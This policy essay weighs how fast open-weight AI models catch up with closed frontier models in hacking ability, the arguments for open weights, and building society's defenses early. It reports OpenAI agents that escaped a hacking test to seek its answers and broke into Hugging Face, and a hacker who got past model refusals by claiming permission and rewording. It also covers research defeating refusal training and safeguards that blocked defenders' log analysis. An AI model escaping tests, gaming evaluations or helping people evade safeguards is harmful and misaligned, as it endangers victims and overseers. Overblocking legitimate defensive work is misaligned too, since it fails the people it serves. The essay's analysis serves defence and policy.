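| Anthropic's expectation | similar models from many companies | October 2026 to April 2027 |
| Analysts cited by BestHub | similar models at other laboratories | October 2026 to October 2027 |

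On September 29, Anthropic said that open-weight models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that Z.ai's model, like Mythos Preview, was good at building complete exploits by itself. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of the paper's simulated tests. Z.ai had announced the model in mid-August and planned to publish the weights about two weeks later, so on this reading the lag was four to six months.

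Anthropic had an interest in that verdict, since it justified the company's decision to restrict Mythos Preview and made a competitor look careless. Other evidence is mixed. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview's reported score on ExploitBench. But Barry estimated that GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind. If that estimate counts from the model's release, GLM-5.3 was level with closed models from about February, before Mythos Preview. Help Net Security reported that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of the 13 multistage attacks that Irregular set it. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but the company had seen closed models begin the same progression with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

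By November, the evidence for a match was stronger. In the Vals test on simulated company networks, DeepSeek's model came within about 8 percentage points of OpenAI's restricted model, which was newer than Mythos Preview. The-geek.ru's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* adds that an attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. The forecast of August to November therefore looks correct, though the tests differ on whether the match came near the start or the end of that period.

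However, nobody outside AISI could have made that forecast in April, because AISI didn't publish the range of 4 to 7 months until July. A forecaster who used the lag that held for most of 2025 would have expected the match between October and February, and on Anthropic's reading it came earlier. The forecasts about other companies were also too late, at least for the first one to catch up. By July, OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.6 had passed Mythos Preview on ExploitBench.

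### Why a jump weakens the forecast

AISI's range might not hold after a jump like Mythos Preview's. As an invented example, suppose closed and open-weight models both gain 5 points a month on some test, with open-weight models four months behind. At the start of April, the best closed model scores 60 and the best open-weight model scores 40. Then a new closed model scores 80.

At 5 points a month, open-weight models reach 60 in August and 80 in December, so the lag at the new level is eight months. Adding the usual four months would wrongly predict a score of 80 in August, because that lag was measured during steady progress and the jump added four months' worth of progress in a day.

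The error can also be in the opposite direction, because open-weight models may jump as well if the jump came from a method that others can copy. Z.ai more than doubled its ExploitBench score between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which is the main reason the Mythos forecast turned out to be right. One such success is weak evidence that the next jump will be as easy to copy.

Experts who relied on the gap between open-weight and closed models did no better. In July, Drew Dennison, a co-founder of the code security company Semgrep, told SC Media that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at writing exploits. He was right about the models then available, but GLM-5.3 came out several weeks later. In the same article, Srinivas Mukkamala, who runs the security company Securin, overstated the speed when he said that frontier abilities became open-weight "in a few weeks".

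### What its supporters ask for

In July 2026, after reports that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a ban in a post the company published. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also argued that a ban would not stop attackers, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

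Amodei's main worry is that authoritarian governments will build more powerful models than the US has. This worry applies whether or not the weights are public, and he suggests the most dangerous model might be one the Chinese military keeps secret. His second worry is misuse, which open weights make harder to prevent. He asks for tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

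Chip controls and action against distillation would tend to lengthen the lag, because the leading open-weight developers are Chinese. Amodei says that distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier. Testing before release would still be useful if the lag were zero, but Amodei acknowledges that it would need to be global to work. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons because China would benefit too.

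None of this would put the US government in control of the lag. An open-weight developer in another country decides when to publish, and Z.ai itself chose the final two weeks of delay before releasing GLM-5.3's weights. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who believed it was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. A supporter of the lag can reply that partial influence is enough, since an extra month helps defenders whoever controls the rest. This is true for a defense that is nearly ready, but a plan that needs ten months can't rely on a lag that a competitor can end by releasing its weights.

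Many people also suspect that the argument serves the companies that make it. Pilz and colleagues themselves expect the first developer to reach a new capability to face less competition, or even hold a monopoly, until others catch up. Anthropic did not sign the July letter in support of open weights, and Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* called Anthropic's own statement ambiguous. Amodei answers that protecting American companies from competition "has never been my goal".

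The companies' interests are less simple than this suspicion assumes. According to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, OpenAI signed the letter late, though it also sells closed models. Open release can also protect a leading company. Willison (2026) reproduced an October 2022 email in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3, which he thought would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new projects to raise money. A company's motives are therefore a poor guide to whether the lag is useful, but they matter more for judging particular proposals. Action against distillation directly protects Anthropic's product, while mandatory testing would apply to Anthropic's own models and, in the version Amodei favors, exempt less capable models built by startups and universities.

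In August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in *The Defender's Window* that open-weight models were only a few months behind the frontier in cyber skills, and that the next one, due at the end of the month, would probably make the threat much worse. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills* identified that model as GLM-5.3 from a link in the essay. Brockman urged organizations to give their security teams AI agents and start testing their own systems immediately. As an example, he had ChatGPT check his personal website, where it found 13 issues in about 15 minutes and fixed them in about an hour.

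The date in Brockman's warning came from the open-weight developer's own schedule, so it gave defenders about two weeks at most, when an advance indicator should have given them months. Brockman also admitted that OpenAI had underestimated its own models' real-world cyber abilities. Such underestimates are a problem for the whole method, because a forecast can't start until the closed developer recognizes what its model can do.

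A correct forecast helps only if people act on it. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview in April. But the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency began scanning government systems with Mythos that summer, according to reports cited by SC Media, shortly after the government lifted its temporary export restrictions on the model. By then, much of the time before GLM-5.3 had passed. For biology, a lag of months is too short even if people use all of it. Amodei expects defense against an engineered pandemic virus to take several years at best.

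The next lag period has begun with Claude Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported in November that the model had rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws in Anthropic's own test. An engineer at Mozilla said it roughly doubled the previous version's results at finding bugs in Firefox. If the lag is still 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model will match Mythos 5.2 between March and June 2027, or later if it is another jump that others find hard to copy.

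## The case for open weights even at the frontier

The delay before open-weight models match a closed model mainly helps organizations that can use the closed model in the meantime. A company without access has to wait as long as the attackers do. Advocates of open weights object to this inequality, and some would see the end of the delay as a gain.

Their best-known statement is an open letter to Washington, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The chipmaker Nvidia published it on July 24 with 25 signatories, including Meta, IBM and Hugging Face. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the letter to the release of Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models. Willison says Microsoft organized the letter. By August 3, Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories, including Google, Amazon and OpenAI.

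The signatories admit that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. They still want the US government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to give startups and researchers more access to computing power. They don't ask companies to publish their best models, and several keep their own best models closed.

Nathan Lambert, who used to build open models at the research institute Ai2, defends open weights but hopes they stay a few months behind closed models. In April 2026, the week Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, he published *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* in his newsletter, Interconnects. He objected that people were turning an uncertain risk in one field, hacking, into a case against open models in general, but he also called the delay before open models catch up "a total blessing". In July, he wrote in *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*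 that publishing the weights of a model alone at the frontier would pose serious risks.

Advocates make four arguments: defenders need models as capable as attackers', outsiders find faults, concentrated power is dangerous, and earlier alarms were false. If open models don't lag behind closed ones, some of these arguments get stronger, but the last gets much weaker.

### Equal access for attackers and defenders

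The signatories argue that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparably capable models to detect and respond to them. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said open models are the fastest way to give defenders those capabilities, "not just the biggest companies" (Forlini, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, 2026). Z.ai made a similar argument for GLM-5.3. It said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, and it offered to scan open-source projects for more (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026).

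Amodei doubts that broad access favors defenders. In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, he calls the opposite "at least as likely" and gives biology as his example. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, has the same doubt about cybersecurity. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, he argues that a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't.

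These positions are compatible, because defenders may need the models, as the signatories say, and still gain less from them than attackers do. Whether losing the delay before open release hurts a particular defender depends on who can use the capability during that delay.

Take an invented hospital that needs 60 days with a capable model to find and fix its flaws, while attackers need 7 days with the same model to prepare an attack. A closed model gains the ability on day 0. The open-weight match arrives on day 120, or on day 0 if there is no lag. The hospital is exposed from the day the attack is ready until the day the fixes are in place:

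| Who can use the closed model before the open release | Days exposed, 120-day lag | Days exposed, no lag |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the hospital nor the attackers | 53 | 53 |
| Attackers, who get past its safeguards on day 60 | 113 | 53 |
| The hospital's software supplier, which fixes the flaws by day 60 | 0 | 53 |

In the first case, losing the lag does not harm the hospital, because it and the attackers start on the same day either way. In the second, the hospital is better off without a lag. In the third, it loses all its protection.

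The second and third cases both happen. *6 months to live for open models* (Lambert, 2026) points out that a group on the chat service Discord got unauthorized access to Mythos while Anthropic was still limiting it to a small private test. But selected defenders also had early access to Mythos, and Mozilla has begun to fix flaws that researchers found in Firefox with a restricted model. A hospital that uses Firefox benefits from those repairs without access to the model, but if it also depends on old record-keeping software whose maker has no such access, it gets no help with flaws in that software.

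Advocates are right that, at zero lag, defenders without privileged access get the model on the same day as attackers. But as Papadatos argues, equal access doesn't change the hospital's 60 days or the attackers' 7 days. The hospital also needs staff and hardware to use the model.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The advocates' main example comes from July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The agents uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's machines, then stole credentials and spread through several internal computing clusters over a weekend. They were OpenAI models that had escaped from a test of their hacking ability and were looking for the answers to it. OpenAI (2026) identified them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both running with reduced refusals.

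Hugging Face's automated monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts, caught the intrusion. The company then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what the agents had done. It first tried closed frontier models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The logs contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from planning one.

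Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. This also kept the logs, and the stolen credentials in them, inside the company.

The case is good evidence that safeguards on closed models can obstruct defenders at the worst time. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its program for trusted cyber users only after the attack. Earlier vetting would probably have prevented the blocked requests, but it would not have kept the logs in-house.

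The incident is much weaker evidence that defenders need open weights at the frontier. Hugging Face investigated the attack with GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, a model released in December 2025. GLM-5.2 was well behind the models that had attacked Hugging Face, but it was good enough to read the logs. Finding the flaws before the attackers did might have required a stronger model, but nobody tested this.

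An open model as capable as a seven-month-old closed one could do this job, so ending the lag would probably not have changed the outcome.

People have drawn opposite lessons from the case. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said on X that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security", and he saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones perform. Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to vet a model they can run themselves and have it ready before an attack. The lack of refusals that helped Hugging Face also helps attackers. In SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks. Hugging Face's business is hosting AI models, so its staff could set one up in an emergency far more easily than a hospital's could.

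### What outsiders can find

The signatories also warn that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, whereas many people can examine and improve an open one. They compare this with open-source software, whose code anyone can read and repair. Mazin Gilbert, who directs the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, made the same point in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, saying that everyone can see an open model's vulnerabilities, so people can fix them.

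Outside researchers do find weaknesses in refusal training. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by Thinking Machines, an American developer of open-weight models, credits researchers who studied weights directly with discovering that carefully optimized strings of text can defeat this training, that removing a single pattern from the model's internal activity can switch it off, and that it mostly affects the first few words of an answer. Closed developers use refusal training too, so they can learn from these results.

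Fixing what they find is harder. When programmers repair open-source software, most users want the update, but an attacker who has downloaded a model has no reason to replace it with a safer version.

At zero lag, researchers could study a frontier model's weights on the day it appeared, which would help with faults that only the most capable models have. But by then it would be too late to withdraw the model. Thinking Machines suggests giving vetted safety researchers access to the weights before public release, which would produce much of the same knowledge earlier.

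Open release also doesn't let outsiders examine models that developers never release. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI says it never meant to publish. Outsiders learned how capable it was from the attack. A policy of publishing finished products would have made no difference, but independent evaluators working inside OpenAI might have found out sooner.

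### Concentration of power

Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute regards preventing a mass concentration of power as the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review. The signatories similarly worry that if a few companies supply everyone, a breach or a bad decision at one of them will affect all its customers.

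Governments can also use this dependence. In June 2026, the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5. According to a Financial Times report cited by Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, the British government has since been assessing what losing American models would cost its businesses and how much more vulnerable to cyberattacks they would be. The US government could not have cut Britain off from weights already stored on British servers. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, in the Journal of Democracy, extends the argument to activists and considers open weights their only means of fighting authoritarianism.

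Amodei replies that open models solve only part of the problem, since people still need computing power to train and run them. Lambert's own rough figures support this point. He guessed that a model the size of Mythos would need around 100 Nvidia H100 chips, costing about $10,000 a day. A government can afford that, but most activists can't. They could rent the model from a hosting company, which would make them dependent on a supplier again, though they would have several to choose from.

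Open models can provide most of this protection even if they lag closed ones by a few months. If Britain lost access to American models, it could still do most of the same work with an open one. Open weights at the frontier are necessary for this protection only if a lead of a few months could give a company or a government lasting power, for instance by speeding up its research so much that nobody else could catch up. Anyone who expects that has a serious reason to want the lag gone, but has to weigh it against the warning time that everyone would lose.

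Lambert also expects strong open models to slow AI development for economic reasons. They force closed developers to charge less, which leaves those developers less money for building the next model and makes investors more cautious. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist". Lambert agrees and welcomes the extra time. The effect should be largest at zero lag, because closed developers would have no better model to sell. Society would lose its warning time, but the dangerous capabilities might arrive later. Nobody has measured the effect, and Lambert doesn't expect it to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the most valuable companies.

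### The record of earlier alarms

In 2019, OpenAI withheld the weights of GPT-2 because of fears about misuse, and in 2023 GPT-4 prompted a second wave of warnings about open models. Lambert notes that both waves subsided. Disinformation, which many people had expected to be the first serious harm, turned out to be limited by other factors.

He doesn't claim that every alarm was false. He writes that open image models have already crossed one red line by letting people make sexual deepfakes of others without their consent. He finds the danger from a model like Mythos more tangible than earlier dangers, and accepts that cyber abuse might make it "morally grey" to release text models above some level of ability.

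The earlier false alarms are a reason to distrust confident predictions of disaster, but they are weak evidence about a model that can do what GPT-2 and GPT-4 could not. They are even weaker evidence about a world without a lag, because the open releases that turned out to be harmless mostly came months after closed models of similar ability. That delay, which Lambert estimated in April at 6 to 18 months, may have helped keep those releases safe.

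Some of Lambert's reassurances haven't lasted. In April he expected the best open models to fall further behind closed ones, and he thought the cost of running a model like Mythos would keep it from most attackers. By July he had shortened his estimate of the lag to 3 to 5 months, and by November an attack with DeepSeek's model in the Vals simulation cost $2 to $3.

He might still be right about the harm, which he predicted in July would be "relatively minor" if Mythos were released with open weights. GLM-5.3 now provides a rough test of that prediction. Attackers were already using open tools before its weights came out. In August, Axios reported that researchers at the firm Dream had found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government. One such attack doesn't refute a prediction of minor harm, and because victims can take a long time to discover an intrusion, a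 few months without a disaster wouldn't confirm it.

### Who profits from openness

Many of the letter's signatories would make money from what they recommend. Anyone who downloads a model needs chips to run it, and Nvidia sells most of them. Meta earns its money from advertising, and NDTV's *The Great AI Rift* observes that giving models away therefore costs it little and undercuts rivals that charge for theirs. Replit builds products on other companies' models, and its president told Forlini (*Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, 2026) that Chinese models would "apply some price pressure". Lambert's company, Interconnects AI, signed too.

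Closed developers have at least as much at stake. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) noted that Anthropic, the only frontier laboratory that didn't sign, was heading for a stock market listing that could value it at a trillion dollars. Lambert calls its campaign against distillation "regulatory capture", meaning that the company would use government rules to shut out competitors. Forlini suspects that OpenAI signed mainly because it fears a government that decides which models companies may offer.

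A company's statements are more informative when they go against its interest. Hugging Face, which depends on open models, defended the safeguards that had just obstructed it. Thinking Machines, which publishes weights, wrote that doing so "indiscriminately is not a safe path forward".

### Advocates who accept testing

Thinking Machines wants developers to widen access in stages: first to defenders, then to vetted researchers, then to the public through a service the developer can monitor, and finally, if the evidence allows, by publishing the weights. Before releasing its model Inkling, the company ran internal tests, gave four outside organizations early access, and trained a version to comply with harmful requests. It concluded that Inkling added no material risk beyond that of existing open models. The company hasn't yet specified what evidence would justify moving a more dangerous model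 from one stage to the next.

If open-weight models matched closed ones with no delay, developers could replace some of the lost warning time by offering a frontier model only through a service before releasing its weights. During that period the model is in effect closed, and defenders can prepare. But the period lasts only until another developer publishes the weights of an equivalent model.

The Manhattan Institute's proposed schedule of open releases also depends on independent risk evaluations. Lambert wants governments to build the capacity to test models themselves, and would consider regulating narrow skills such as hacking if the tests justified it. He opposes a ban in the US alone because attackers would download the model elsewhere.

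Sacks rejects the whole approach. He calls a regulatory agency for AI "a DMV for AI", after the American motor vehicle offices notorious for slow service, and predicts long queues for model approval while China goes ahead. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* also considers government restriction a greater risk at present than open models.

The letter is compatible with both camps' positions. Its signatories support rigorous evaluation but want protections to respond to "real and demonstrated harms". When open models lag behind closed ones, a harm can appear first in a closed model, which its developer can still withdraw. If there is no lag, the first demonstration may come from a model that anyone can already download.

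## The case for building society's defenses first

Defenders can also start before anyone has demonstrated a danger. Governments and companies would decide now which defenses they need, fund them and set dates for finishing them, whatever the next evaluation finds. Suppose a defense takes a time R to build, and the work begins a time A before the first closed model has the dangerous capability. The defense is ready when the open-weight match arrives if

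R ≤ L + A

With no lag, A has to be at least as long as R. A nine-month defense would have to start by April 1 to be ready for a model whose weights appear the following January 1. The detection delay d is no longer part of the condition, so the plan works even if evaluators miss the capability altogether. But A can't be calculated, because nobody knows when the capability will appear. Planners can only start early and begin with the slowest defenses.

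### From a capability to a harm

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues offer a way to decide which defenses to build. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability, treating its existence and spread as given. The idea comes from climate policy, where mitigation cuts emissions and adaptation prepares for the warming that happens anyway. For AI, mitigation means changing the model or limiting who can use it. The researchers expect this to get harder as training gets cheaper. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained 56 models with more computation than GPT-3.

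The framework divides the path to harm into five steps, with a type of intervention just before each one. Its running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends a fraudulent message tailored to one person:

| Step | In the example | What can be done just before it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a general-purpose model | Leave out the harmful ability or train the model to refuse |
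| Diffusion | The criminal gets access to the model | Release in stages, or only through a monitored service |
| Use | The model writes messages to an arms manufacturer's staff | Avoidance: make staff contact details hard to find, threaten punishment |
| Initial harm | An employee is fooled and the criminal reaches secret files | Defense: train staff, flag suspicious messages, let few people open the files |
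| Impact | A foreign state buys the files and copies the weapon | Remedy: plant false documents among the real ones |

Only the last three rows are adaptation measures, and only they still help after somebody has published the weights of a capable model without safeguards. Some of them will stay useful longer than others. Training staff to notice suspicious messages probably becomes less useful as models write more convincing ones, but a rule that two colleagues must approve access to a secret file works however convincing the message is.

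Adaptation can prevent most of the harm from a new model and still leave a society worse off than before the model came out. In an invented example, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed and each success costs $1 million, so the expected damage is $20 million a year. Defenses that halve the attempts, the success rate and the cost per success reduce it to $2.5 million. If a free model then makes attempts ten times as common, the damage rises to $25 million, compared with $200 million without the defenses.

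For this reason, Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to keep adapting, rather than as a finished set of defenses. Adaptation is a cycle of three steps. People identify and assess the risks, then find and evaluate possible responses, then implement the best ones and measure whether they work. The results inform the next round. Each step can fail. For example, countries took decades to act against smoking after the harm was widely understood, and they have much less time to respond to AI.

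Two of the paper's nine recommendations also depend on delays that may disappear. One is for companies to release frontier models in stages, so that society has longer to adapt. The other is for governments to encourage defensive uses of AI, which should work better, according to the paper, while widely available models are weaker than frontier ones. Both recommendations lose much of their value if people can already download an equivalent model for free.

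### Controls without a physical bottleneck

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think governments should rely mainly on resilience. They made the case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, and returned to it in a second essay for the institute in May 2026.

Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI with nuclear weapons. Limiting the spread of the bomb required a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. The limits were partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make. They see no such bottleneck for AI, because the main techniques are public and a rival state can match the most capable models within months. To make controls hold, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and even access to capable closed ones, and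 it would need a licensing agency with continuing power over releases. A single discovery that made training much cheaper could still defeat these controls, and the damage would be worse if everyone had relied on them.

This overstates the difference from uranium, since advanced chips are also a physical bottleneck, and a shortage of them is slowing Chinese developers. Kapoor and Narayanan accept export controls on chips as a modest way for a country to protect its lead, but they doubt that the controls can keep dangerous capabilities from becoming widely available. A chip shortage can delay the first dangerous open-weight model, but it does little to stop people from copying the model once it exists. Toner, who also used the comparison with uranium, concluded that a temporary delay was still worth having. That benefit disappears if open-weight models match closed ones immediately, which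 strengthens Kapoor and Narayanan's argument.

Building society's defenses first would mean strengthening the points where an attacker has to do something in the physical world or break into a particular system. Someone planning a biological attack needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Governments can tighten the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials, and pay trusted experts to try to get around these measures. For cybersecurity, the essay proposes AI-assisted testing of schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, and extending rewards for reporting flaws beyond technology companies' products.

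The history of the internet supports building defenses first, up to a point. When self-spreading programs called worms caused billions of dollars in damage, the lasting response was better browsers, automated testing and faster repairs, and nobody restricted access to computers. Fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks, have for years been better than people at finding some flaws. They are free and have helped defenders a lot. But a fuzzer only finds the flaw, whereas a model like Claude Mythos Preview can also turn it into a working attack. The essay acknowledges that the earlier transition was painful too, when 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites.

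The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) also warns that focusing on keeping advanced models from attackers could divert funds and political attention from upgrading cyber infrastructure.

### The Five Eyes call

On June 22, 2026, the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) jointly warned business leaders that they expected frontier AI to transform both attack and defense. In their *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), published by the US National Security Agency, they wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months."

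The agencies asked organizations to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install security updates faster, deal with old software that no longer gets updates, limit who can reach critical systems, and rehearse their response to a break-in. In Bernardi and colleagues' terms, the first four are mostly defense and the last is mostly remedy. The agencies acknowledged that none of this is new. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview two months earlier, so the agencies had evidence of danger, but they didn't make the work conditional on any threshold or test. They also set no deadlines and offered no money.

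The statement doesn't mention open-weight models. Tom Uren, who writes a newsletter on cybersecurity policy, made that connection four days later in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026). He took the agencies to believe that nobody could still restrict AI's hacking abilities to well-meaning users. Governments were then arguing over export bans and stronger safeguards for Mythos. Uren called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and thought governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a Mythos-level model on a desktop computer.

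Uren's main example was a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Investigators learned the man's name because he carelessly edited his résumé on a compromised server he was using to launch attacks. He told the models that he had permission to test the companies' security. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he reworded the request and carried on. Uren thinks the same man could now use Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs locally.

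The case is good evidence that ordinary hacking no longer needs a frontier model. It doesn't show that the dispute over Mythos was already moot. GLM-5.3, which Anthropic considered comparable to Mythos Preview, came out about two months after Uren's article, and defenders with early access to Mythos could use that time. But Uren's advice was already right in June for an organization that needed a year to replace its old software.

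### Paying before the danger is confirmed

Planners who build defenses in advance have to choose which threats to prepare for without a test result to guide them. Bernardi and colleagues suggest starting from one harm and working backward through the actions that could lead to it. For example, a health ministry can plan for a hospital losing its computers without knowing whether the cause will be a phishing message, a dishonest employee or an AI agent. Early funding also has some precedent. Two US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, funded work to harden infrastructure because they expected AI tools that find software flaws to spread.

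Some of the money will go to defenses that nobody turns out to need. Let C be the cost of a defense, p the probability that the threat arrives, and B the harm prevented by having the defense ready on time instead of late. A government that waits for confirmation pays C only if the threat is real. One that builds early also pays when the threat never comes, so building early is worthwhile if

p × B > (1 − p) × C

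If a threat has a 10% probability, a $100 million defense is worth its expected cost only if its net benefit when the threat occurs exceeds $900 million. At a 1% probability, that benefit has to exceed $9.9 billion. This sensitivity is a serious problem because, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, nobody has a sound basis for estimating such probabilities, and forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude.

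They get around this by preferring "no regret" policies, which help whatever happens with AI. A defense that earns back its cost in ordinary use is worth building regardless of p. Hospital backup systems are useful in a power cut, and tighter control of dangerous pathogens also hinders terrorists who don't use AI. This is a good rule for choosing what to build first, but it helps less with an expensive defense that only an AI-assisted attack would justify, such as a large stockpile against a pathogen that doesn't exist yet.

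No-regret defenses were worth buying before anyone worried about AI, but governments often didn't buy them. Kapoor and Narayanan blame the way the US government works. Resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, any of which can hold it up, while the president, acting alone, can restrict an AI company and make it bear most of the burden. A confirmed danger gives a reluctant finance ministry a reason to pay this year, which is a political advantage over a fixed timetable that has to survive several budgets without such a reason.

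The people who pay for a defense receive only a small part of its benefit. A company that screens DNA orders pays for the checks, but they protect everyone. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, cite this as a reason individual organizations tend to underinvest. Bernardi and colleagues ask governments, philanthropists and companies to contribute, but do not say what share each should pay. Kapoor and Narayanan call Anthropic's and OpenAI's programs for defenders important but insufficient.

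The two also see it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies. But this leaves hospitals and taxpayers to pay for protection against risks that those companies' products create. Simons and colleagues think companies that deploy AI agents should help, for example by giving customers tools to detect failures and recover from them. They have designed indicators for judging how much each company contributes and tried them on Microsoft's public documents.

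### Letting resilience set the limit

In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, gave resilience a more formal role in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The framework assesses a release on four dimensions. Three determine how much risk it creates: what the model enables people to do, who might misuse it, and where people will run it. The fourth, societal resilience, determines how much of that risk a society can safely absorb. A release crosses the framework's threshold when it creates more risk than society can safely absorb.

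The same model could therefore be too dangerous to publish this year and acceptable in three years, after hospitals have replaced their software. Under the framework, developers would publish models whose risk was broadly acceptable, restrict or stage the release of those with intermediate risk, and suspend the release of the most dangerous. They would judge a model by what a well-resourced attacker could make it do after further training, and set stricter limits for open weights than for closed models.

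This principle is sensible because a given ability does less harm where defenses are good. Applying it requires knowing how resilient a society is, but Tse and colleagues provide no scale for measuring resilience and instead ask for a "holistic judgment" of all four dimensions.

Society's defenses are hard to measure. The best available attempt, *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025), collects indicators of how exposed a country is, how well it could cope just after an attack, and how well it is adapting over the longer term. Some of the possible indicators are indirect. For example, the number of people who use GitHub, a site for sharing code, might stand in for the supply of cybersecurity professionals.

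Gandhi and colleagues tried the method on Australia. They could use an existing index of health security for biological risks, but they found no cybersecurity index detailed enough to use, and much of the other data was out of date. They identified specific weaknesses, including in medical stockpiles and the screening of purchases of chemical and biological materials, but produced no overall score. Without an agreed standard or comparable results from other countries, they could not tell whether Australia was resilient enough. They describe the method as a preliminary input to risk assessment.

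Governments can use measurements of resilience to decide where to spend money next, but developers can't use them to show that a society is able to cope with a particular model. Even good indicators would count defenses without establishing that they work, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts to build resilience as "uneven and largely untested".

The November framework also refers to the resilience of "the receiving society", but people in every country can download a published model. A developer that based its limit on Australia's resilience would expose countries with weaker hospitals and no stockpiles. To be safe, it would have to base the limit on the least resilient country that attackers could reach, and almost any dangerous model would exceed that limit. Resilience can also fall after a release, for instance when a government cuts a budget, and the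 developer can't then withdraw the weights.

### Weak targets and harms that cannot be undone

Attackers look for weak targets within a country too. If 950 of 1,000 hospitals fix their systems, a criminal group with a cheap AI agent can scan all 1,000 and attack the other 50, so ransomware attacks might fall by much less than 95%. When scanning took skilled labor, some weak hospitals escaped because no attacker had time to find them. Simons and colleagues similarly argue that a shortage of labor used to limit harmful projects, and that AI agents remove this limit.

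Defenders can respond by helping the weakest organizations first and by repairing software that thousands of them share. Redundancy also helps, because an attack on one hospital does less damage if its patients can move to another that still works. But asking business leaders to act voluntarily is likely to have the most effect on companies that already have security teams, which makes everyone else a more attractive target.

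For some harms, recovering afterward is not enough. Societies often learn to cope with a technology through its failures, as they did with computer worms, and this works if the early failures are small enough to survive. A hospital can restore its records from a backup, but no remedy brings back people who have died in a pandemic. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that some damage could be permanent if a danger goes unchecked even briefly. Against such a threat, avoidance and defense have to work the first time. This makes it more urgent to build defenses early, but it is also a reason to withhold the weights until those defenses exist.

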